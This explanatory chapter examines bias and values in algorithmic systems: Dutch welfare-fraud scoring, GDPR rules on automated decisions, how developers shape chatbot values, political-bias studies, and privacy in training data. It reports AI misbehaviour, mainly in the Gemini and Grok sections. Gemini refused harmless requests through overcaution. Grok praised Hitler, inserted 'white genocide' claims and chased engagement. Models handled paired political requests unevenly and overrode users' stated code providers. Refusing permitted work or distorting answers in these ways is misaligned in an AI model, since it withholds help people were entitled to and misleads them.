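Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built by the consultancy Accenture, to score each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model after a two-year search in which reporters sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries for training data, model files and code. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the search succeeded partly through luck, because Rotterdam officials sent the reporters some key information by accident.

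The reporters ran the model on their own computers, which let them change one characteristic of an invented person, keep the others fixed and see how the score changed. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED concluded that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers were among those who fared worse. The model used more than 300 characteristics, including the length of a person's last relationship, whether they played sport, and a caseworker's opinion of how persuasive they were. A city would have trouble justifying the use of such information to pay welfare, let alone to flag people for suspected fraud.

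van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have spotted the bias before using the model by examining its categories against the history of Dutch welfare. A careful reader of the list would certainly have stopped at gender and language. Measuring how far those entries moved a score still took a test, and Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

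The city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The journalists published two years later, though some accounts credit them with ending the model's use.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam started work on its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were screening every welfare application and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening, so that investigators would visit fewer people and find errors more often. Amsterdam projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

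The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its developers left out gender, nationality and postcode. They dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The labels came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" had been partly subjective.

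#### The first results

Leaving out nationality did not make the results equal. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. Among the people it flagged, however, 39.6% of Dutch citizens were wrongly flagged, compared with 33.3% of non-citizens. As with COMPAS, the direction of the bias depended on the measure. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

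To do this, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. Suppose 60 of 100 past cases with a non-Western nationality have the label "investigation-worthy", compared with 45 of 100 with a Western one. If each of those 60 non-Western cases counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.19, the weighted totals are 52.5 with the label and 47.5 without it. Weights of 1.17 and 0.86 produce the same totals for the Western group, so nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. The method requires each past applicant's nationality even though the finished model never uses it. It also removes the original difference whether it came from investigators' prejudice or from real differences in how often people made errors.

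In tests, reweighting removed nearly all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. When the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, the gaps reappeared in the opposite direction.

| Who screened the applications | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
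| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no Western/non-Western gap | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The first model's errors showed the opposite pattern to the caseworkers'. The reversal described earlier is one possible explanation. It would occur if caseworkers had referred women and Dutch citizens on weaker grounds, but it would not explain why the pattern flipped again in the pilot.

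Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting also widened this gap. The city had not checked for this side effect.

#### Stopping the pilot

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte.

The journalists found that Smart Check caused more investigations in the pilot and was barely better than caseworkers at picking out applications with errors. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no results from the same period to compare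 it with.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias figures. Suppose the pilot covered equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 160 people, a tenth of the total. A 22% gap would then mean that 88 were women and 72 were men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. With numbers like these, the city could have neither shown nor ruled out that the model discriminated by sex.

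### Was Smart Check badly built or a bad idea?

People who worked on Smart Check tend to think the experiment ended too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. Some of the problems looked fixable. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for real applicants. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, though not necessarily the bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, also objects that stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city already knew were biased. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

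Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks no amount of refinement would have helped. Equalising errors between two large groups can leave a smaller group worse off, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and the problem is harder to detect in smaller groups. The Participation Council also objected to the use of personal data. It wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. De Zwart asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not claimed them.

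One failed pilot cannot show that a fair fraud score is impossible, especially when its model was trained on 3,400 subjective labels. But the council's privacy objection applies even to a perfectly fair model, which would still have processed the data of every honest applicant to find a few dishonest ones. Whether that is worth doing is a value judgement, but the city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

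### What the GDPR says about automated decisions

Smart Check flagged applications but did not reject them itself. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether an investigation was justified, another investigated, and a third made the decision. The legal position of most fraud scores depends on this kind of human review.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them that are based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Dutch law uses the second exception to let public bodies automate many decisions, but not those based on profiling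 (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

Having a person approve the final decision does not always avoid the ban on automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The ruling could also cause problems for welfare offices, because flagging someone for investigation might count as a decision too.

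In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took a fairly permissive view of selecting people by risk. Public bodies may do so without a special law, provided that any serious consequence follows only after meaningful human intervention. The official who intervenes must understand how the selection works and be able to judge whether it was right in the particular case. The public body must check for discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals, and tell people about the selection. An ordinary, expected check does not normally affect someone significantly, but repeated checks might, and so might automatically storing a risk label or sharing it for other uses. The regulator also notes that a system that marks 1% of applicants as high-risk has profiled the other 99% too.

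Legal scholars dispute this reading. Çapkurt objects that the court asked how strongly a score influences the official, while the regulator emphasises how well the official understands it (cited in Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*). This is a good objection, because an official can understand a model thoroughly and still follow it every time. The government has adopted the regulator's advice, and in March 2025 the responsible minister, Struycken (2025), told the Dutch senate that he saw no sign that the advice was less strict than the court.

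Practice lags behind both readings. Drouen and colleagues asked Dutch public bodies whether they used automated risk selection. Of the 50 that replied, 11 said they did and 5 did not know. In interviews with 11 bodies, the researchers found that staff had generally not considered the risk of discrimination explicitly when developing and managing these tools. Many bodies said that a flag does not change how an official handles a case, but the researchers thought this assumption needed testing. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that secrecy about risk profiling leaves people powerless to challenge it. Someone who does not know that a score prompted a decision can make little use of a right to contest that decision.

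The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by member states dropped the amendment, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that three-way talks with the Commission and the European Parliament come next. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a new law.

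## Writing values into language models

A welfare fraud score estimates only how likely each person is to have committed fraud, so its developers can check it against past cases. People ask chatbots about anything, including abortion, Taiwan and their neighbours' religion, so developers cannot approve every answer in advance. Instead, they set general preferences, mostly during post-training, the stage after a language model has learned from bulk text. Before post-training, it is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training teaches it to answer questions in a certain tone and to refuse some of them.

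### From raters to answers

Most post-training includes preference training, which uses people's choices between answers to shape what the model writes:

1. The developer writes instructions telling raters what makes one answer better than another.
2. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters picked.
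4. The developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI described hiring about 40 contractors to label training data and grade the finished models. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading. Both rankings are reasonable, but they could lead to different answers to a question about picking locks.

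Raters disagree about good answers just as they do about offensive tweets, and preference training can turn a small majority into near unanimity. Suppose a share *s* of raters prefers answer A to answer B. In the standard version of the method, the reward model learns a gap of ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) between the two scores. Step 4, carried through to its mathematical optimum, then multiplies the chatbot's earlier odds of giving A rather than B by

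(*s* / (1 − *s*))<sup>1/*β*</sup>

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer about abortion to a frank one, and the chatbot used to give each equally often, a *β* of 1 makes it give the cautious answer 60% of the time. With a *β* of 0.2 the figure is 88%, and with 0.1 it is 98%. A developer who picks *β* because the chatbot writes better also decides how much of the minority's preference survives.

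Developers can also write their principles down. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a language model compares answers against a list of principles, doing part of the raters' job. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a "chain of command", which ranks OpenAI's rules above those of a business that builds on its model, and the business's rules above the user's requests. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) illustrates a refusal rule with a chatbot told to avoid content about real public figures. When a student asks it for a homework essay on Taylor Swift, it should decline, and the student may never see the rule.

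Such a rule is often part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The developer can rewrite these in minutes without retraining the model. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes an instruction from August 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to treat recent export controls like any other political topic, giving a fair account and no personal opinion.

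| Route | What the developer decides | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Rater instructions | What makes an answer better | Little, apart from examples in research papers |
| Preference training | Whose choices count, and how strongly | Little |
| Written principles | Which considerations come first | Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs |
| Refusal rules | Which requests to decline | General policies, but not the training examples |
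| System prompt | Tone, topics and exceptions | Anthropic and xAI publish many of theirs, but most companies do not |

Companies give several reasons for keeping system prompts secret, including trade secrets and the risk that users will find ways round them. A business that builds on another company's model adds its own instructions, and the two companies may not see all of each other's instructions. Publishing prompts would help only partly, because a prompt shows what the developer intended, which may differ from what the chatbot does. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about how well such instructions work. Some studies found that stating a value reduced unsafe answers, while others found that models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values a user defines.

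### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

If developers' choices matter this much, models from different companies and countries should differ in their politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in early 2026, is the largest test of that idea. Earlier researchers had mostly given chatbots political questionnaires, but small changes in wording can change the answers. Buyl and colleagues wanted a test closer to ordinary use.

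Researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations each model supported. They began with a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, attributed to "someone", and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, using five options from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own account of Snowden neutral. The researchers had also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and they averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags.

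Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arabic-speaking countries were relatively negative about them. Models were more critical of the West when asked in Russian. The researchers compared American models asked in English with Chinese models asked in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models preferred were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

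Models from companies in the same country also differed. Responses from Google's Gemini were more favourable to people with progressive views, while those from xAI's Grok were more favourable to people who stressed national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's looked more international and Baidu's looked closer to official Chinese positions.

### Is it the creators' ideology?

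The study's title claims more than the evidence supports, because nobody measured the creators' ideology. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, as saying that the models align with what are "commonly perceived" to be their creators' views. Even that perception only partly fits the American results. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" rivals such as ChatGPT, yet the study found that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were ideologically similar to Grok.

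The causes are also hard to separate. A Chinese model asked in Chinese differs from an American one asked in English in language, training text and post-training. Comparing Gemini with Grok in English removes only the difference in language. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes because companies disclose too little about how they build their models. The rating step is a smaller source of doubt, because a model that classes praise of activists as ordinary description will rate its own praise as neutral, while another model might rate the same text as positive.

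*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven base models with their post-trained versions. Both models in each pair learned from the same bulk text, so a difference between them should come from what the developer did afterwards. The researchers invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably and swapped the order of the countries, so that a habit of picking the first name would cancel out.

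The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, but after post-training the model favoured China by odds of about 18:1. It also preferred an invented country called Zhaodong to one called Bretherland, so facts about real governments cannot fully explain its preference. A system prompt telling it to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference added by post-training but did not remove it, cutting the odds on the "more justifiably" question from about 22:1 to 4:1.

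Qwen was the most extreme case, but its odds fell to about 2.3 to 1 when the models could explain their reasoning before answering. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their maker's location. Three of the four Chinese models became more favourable to China, and all three Western models became less favourable. But if each model had moved at random, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether any company intended the shift or caused it by accident while training for something else. A base model may also have preferences that their questions fail to bring out.

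Other research finds political leanings before post-training begins. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) compared two pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models on questions about economic cause and effect. The base models already leaned one way, and the post-trained versions leaned further. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found broadly the same patterns of bias in base models as in post-trained ones. The source of a leaning may therefore depend on the topic. "It's the humans, not the data" fairly describes Qwen's answers about China, but not every leaning researchers have measured.

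### Gemini's historical pictures

A company can provide more direct evidence by changing its product and then explaining what went wrong. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Users had asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and Gemini had drawn some of the soldiers as Black or Asian.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults in the tuning. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that some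 of the responses had "shown bias".

Google's original aim was defensible. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog has not specified an ethnicity, and a generator that copies the most common faces in its training data will leave many people out, much as the photo-sharpening tool turned Obama into a white man. Google put variety ahead of fidelity to the data, which suits requests like this one, but it did the same for historical images. The training data did not force that choice. Google said the errors came from its tuning, though no outsider has been able to check that account.

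### Grok's instructions

In 2025, Grok went wrong several times after someone at xAI changed its system prompt. In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and that the company reversed it.

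In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and streaming services. Newsday (2025) reported that when the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok's reply raised the same topic. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, has often made similar claims about South Africa. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

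#### Sixteen hours in July

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Users soon noticed that its answers had moved to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI said that a code update the night before had accidentally added a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company ran experiments to find which of them had done the damage. Its statement, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".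 Together, xAI said, these led Grok to set aside its core values to keep users engaged, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

By xAI's account, then, the instructions put engagement above a responsible answer. Facebook's ad system shows a milder form of the same priority. The same instructions also required Grok to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality", according to the copy of the statement on *Groks instructies*. The published prompts were incomplete too, since Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from their history. xAI emphasises an accident but does not mention that it had deliberately added a similar line only days before.

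An owner's views can affect a chatbot without any instruction to follow them. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (quoted in Willison, 2025).

#### Replaying the old prompts

The New York Times restored Grok's past system prompts one at a time and asked it 41 political questions under each. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the May version declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. After the July instruction to be politically incorrect, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

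This is better causal evidence than a comparison between companies, because the reporters controlled the instructions. It also shows that instructions control a model's answers only crudely. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

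### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. As an example of the problem, it cites an AI model that changed the race and sex of historical figures. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. Under the order, developers may still build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can easily see it.

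In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must require compliance in their contracts and ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model. They must also ask for a way to report answers that break the rules. Neumann and colleagues point out that the order treats system prompts as evidence the government can use to judge a model. Grok's July instructions suggest that a commitment to neutrality in a prompt is weak evidence of neutral answers.

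In *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, Humphreys (2025) argues that the order contradicts itself by demanding unbiased AI while dictating how AI should treat diversity programmes. The objection is strong because the two sides dispute whether such programmes correct an unfairness or create one, so classing them as bias takes a side. A developer who adds no views still accepts the mix of views in the training text, which curators have already filtered. This weakens one possible defence of the order, that it only stops developers from adding their own views.

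De Bie goes further and says that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model always emphasises some things over others. He compares AI companies to newspapers. Democracies protect a free press without requiring newspapers to be neutral, and De Bie would similarly have regulators prevent AI monopolies rather than set ideological limits. The comparison is weaker for a government office that buys one chatbot for all its staff, because they cannot choose a rival one.

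### Measuring balance without defining neutrality

People who disagree about where the political centre lies can still agree that a chatbot is biased if it writes a speech for one party and refuses to write one for the other. Developers have built tests on this idea, including one Anthropic published in November 2025 that pairs requests from opposing sides and checks whether a model helps both equally. Two of Anthropic's Claude models scored 94% and 95%, slightly below models from Google and xAI, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

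A month earlier, OpenAI had published a different test, which looks for faults such as one-sided coverage and political opinions presented as the chatbot's own. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because it includes answers on non-political subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, look for subtler differences between a model's answers to paired requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked for one, but when asked for the same about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements. Their test uses pairs such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. It gives a score for sentiment consistency, which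 is higher when the two answers use similar framing, caveats and scepticism, and one for helpfulness consistency, which is higher when the answers engage with the request.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
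| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.5 graded the answers, including its own, but the ranking stayed the same when other models were the judges. The last two rows are the best reply to De Bie. After training on about 1,000 prompts, a fairly small model treated the two sides much more evenly, so a developer can measure and improve balance in this sense. The gap between the two Grok models also suggests that a company's politics do not determine how balanced its chatbot will be.

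These scores also depend on value judgements. Someone had to decide that socialism and capitalism are counterparts, and that equal treatment is right even when the evidence on the two sides is unequal. During training, an answer received the highest reward when it fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, both written by Gemini. Different samples would have moved the midpoint, and the midpoint of the American gun debate would look extreme in Britain.

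The name of the helpfulness score is also misleading, because the score is an average and does not measure consistency. Suppose full help counts as 1, partial help as 0.5 and a refusal as 0. A chatbot that helps fully with every left-wing request and refuses every right-wing one scores 50%, and so does one that gives partial help with every request. Checking whether a chatbot treats the two sides alike requires a separate score for each side.

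### Assumptions in generated code

A language model's assumptions can also end up in the software it writes. Retraining the model will not change code that a company has already installed.

*A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) gives the example of a function that chooses team leaders. The biased version selects every candidate whose gender is "male", while the unbiased version selects everyone with a leadership score of 90 or more. The unbiased version is much better, but somebody should still ask where the 90 came from and what the leadership score measures.

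Huang and colleagues, whose earlier work Basha and colleagues build on, gave models programming tasks about income, employability and health insurance. All the models produced some biased code, especially about age, gender, region and education, and rewording the request had only a limited effect. The tasks were meant to be sensitive to bias, so the results do not show how common it is in ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues found a commercial bias in which models tended to write code that used services from certain companies, such as Google or Amazon, even when the user had specified another provider, and a programmer who accepts such code may commit an employer to years of payments.

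Basha and colleagues labelled 784 pieces of Python code by hand, then tested whether language models could find the bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 95.7% of the biased code, and 84% of what it flagged was biased according to the labels. An open model, qwen3-coder, caught 80.2%, and nearly a third of its flags were wrong. The researchers had refined their instructions by testing them on Gemini, which may have given it an advantage.

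The labels also depend on what the researchers counted as bias. One of their categories covers code that decides eligibility by applying a fixed cut-off to a protected attribute, such as age. That includes a program that rejects job applicants over 50, but also one that checks whether someone is old enough for a state pension.

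## Collecting, keeping and reusing personal data

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts, and the companies that run the chatbots decide what happens to those conversations. Any developer or data curator handling personal data has to decide what to collect, whether to collect it unless someone objects, how long to keep it, and what else to use it for. More data usually makes a product better or cheaper to build. The developer gets much of that benefit, while much of the risk falls on the people the data describes, some of whom have never used the product.

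### What the GDPR requires of a design

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, these decisions are part of a product's design. "Data protection by design" means that an organisation must build in safeguards while it is deciding how a system will work, and maintain them once the system is running. It may take into account the cost, the available technology and the seriousness of the risk. "Data protection by default" means that the default settings must limit the system to the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This covers how much data the organisation collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores it and who can see it.

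The data a system needs depends on its purpose, which the organisation chooses. A chatbot needs a user's question to answer it. If the company adds "improving our models" as a second purpose, it can argue that it needs the question for that too. It must then have a legal basis for the second purpose, and companies often choose "legitimate interests". This lets an organisation use data without asking people's permission if their rights and interests do not outweigh its reasons. The company makes that value judgement first, and a regulator may later disagree.

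Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which Commission staff discuss AI products with companies before launch. A company can easily change a default at that stage, but withdrawing data that other people have already copied is much harder.

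### Collecting 12.8 billion images

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, released in 2023 for training models that connect images with text. Its curators took the captions and image addresses from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, then filtered out sexual and toxic material. They published links to the images, which each user downloads from the original websites. They warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data. By 2025, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

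Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random 0.1% of the collection and found passports, driving licences, and credit cards with their security codes. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

To count résumés, the auditors searched the images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and discarded unreadable or obviously fake documents, which left 805 résumés. They then looked for a public profile or news article that matched at least three details in each résumé, and found one for 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such résumés in the whole collection, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 after allowing for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and the count leaves out people the auditors could not find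 online.

Some of the résumés disclosed the jobseeker's disability, religion or children's dates of birth. Someone who posts a résumé wants employers to read it, but under contextual integrity she could still object to a company using it to train an image generator. The GDPR protects personal data even if it is public, while California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. Developers who use the collection avoid paying to license pictures, while the jobseekers face a greater risk of identity theft.

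CommonPool's download tool also saves the hidden data that cameras attach to photographs. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The auditors checked 5,000 of these and found that 28.6% included a precise latitude and longitude. Models trained on CommonPool learn from pictures and captions, so the tool could probably have discarded the locations without making the models worse.

#### A free tool for blurring faces

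The curators tried to protect people's faces by running a free face detector, SCRFD, on every image, and the download tool blurs the faces it found. In the curators' comparison, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces and Amazon's paid service, Rekognition, found 93.8%. Hong and colleagues think it plausible that the curators chose SCRFD because it was efficient and free. Even at a hundredth of a cent per image, a paid service would have cost $1.28 million for 12.8 billion images.

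The auditors ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it detected a face where SCRFD had found none, and a manual check confirmed that 854 of these showed real people. At that rate, the whole collection contains 100 to 119 million images with faces that the blurring tool missed. Most of these faces are under 400 square pixels, so they would be hard to recognise. Others are clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

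Paying for Rekognition would have cut the number of unblurred faces by only about a third, since by the curators' figures it misses about 6% of faces instead of 9%. In a collection of billions of pictures, even a very good detector will miss tens of millions of faces, so the decision to collect that many pictures matters more than the choice of detector.

Users can also turn the blurring off, though most have little reason to, because the curators found that models trained on blurred images performed about as well as those trained on the originals. The curators could not have enforced blurring, because anyone with the links can download the original pictures. But they also published the position of every detected face, which makes it easier to extract faces from the images.

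#### Asking to be left out

Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, offers a search tool for finding and removing personal information. To use it, people have to know that the dataset exists and suspect that they are in it. Removing an entry also does not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl obeys these requests, but CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, before many sites began using robots.txt to keep out AI developers. CommonPool's download tool follows requests attached to individual images but ignores current requests that cover a whole site. One of its developers said this was for practical reasons.

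A person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection that overlaps with CommonPool, and asked for them to be removed. One of the curators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset contained only links. The website is responsible for the files, but the dataset helps thousands of strangers find them. CommonPool's curators say that it is for academic research and advise against using it for commercial products, yet they released it under a licence that permits commercial use.

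### How a model memorises personal details

Each time a language model predicts a word during training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely. Much of what the model learns this way, such as grammar, applies to millions of texts. A phone number can't be worked out from these general patterns, so the model can predict it reliably only by storing it.

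A model can store only a small part of its training text. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text may total tens of terabytes. Text that appears many times is more likely to be stored, because each copy pushes the parameters in the same direction.

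Small changes in the probability of each digit can greatly change the probability of the whole number. Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears once in a model's training data, and the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.2. It will produce the full number with probability 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about once in 10 million attempts. If more copies in the training data raise the probability of each digit to 0.9, the model will produce the full number in about 35% of attempts. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that, on average, models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

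Image generators also memorise training images, and researchers have extracted more than a thousand from such models, some by entering the original captions. CommonPool's curators removed duplicate links, but the same picture can appear at several web addresses, as 20 of the 168 résumés did.

Removing duplicates protects people and saves the developer computing time, so their interests hardly conflict. Removing personal details is less straightforward. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that a model may then memorise some of the details that remain. Personal data in a training set does not always leak. Auditors can use membership inference to test whether a particular record was in the data, but they cannot easily determine everything a model has stored.

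### Training on chats by default

Chatbot companies can also train on what their own users write. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 privacy policies and related documents from six large American developers. The documents dated from May 2025, but the researchers also accounted for a change Anthropic made that September. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default.

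| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Not stated | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days if the user opts out |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 18 months by default, or 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat |
| Meta | Yes | Not stated | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | For a limited time |
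| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely |

The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot that Amazon might review and keep users' chats to improve its AI models. Anthropic had previously trained only on chats from people who agreed. Only Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. It also excluded users under 18, while Google asked teenagers to opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI mentioned no exception for users under 18.

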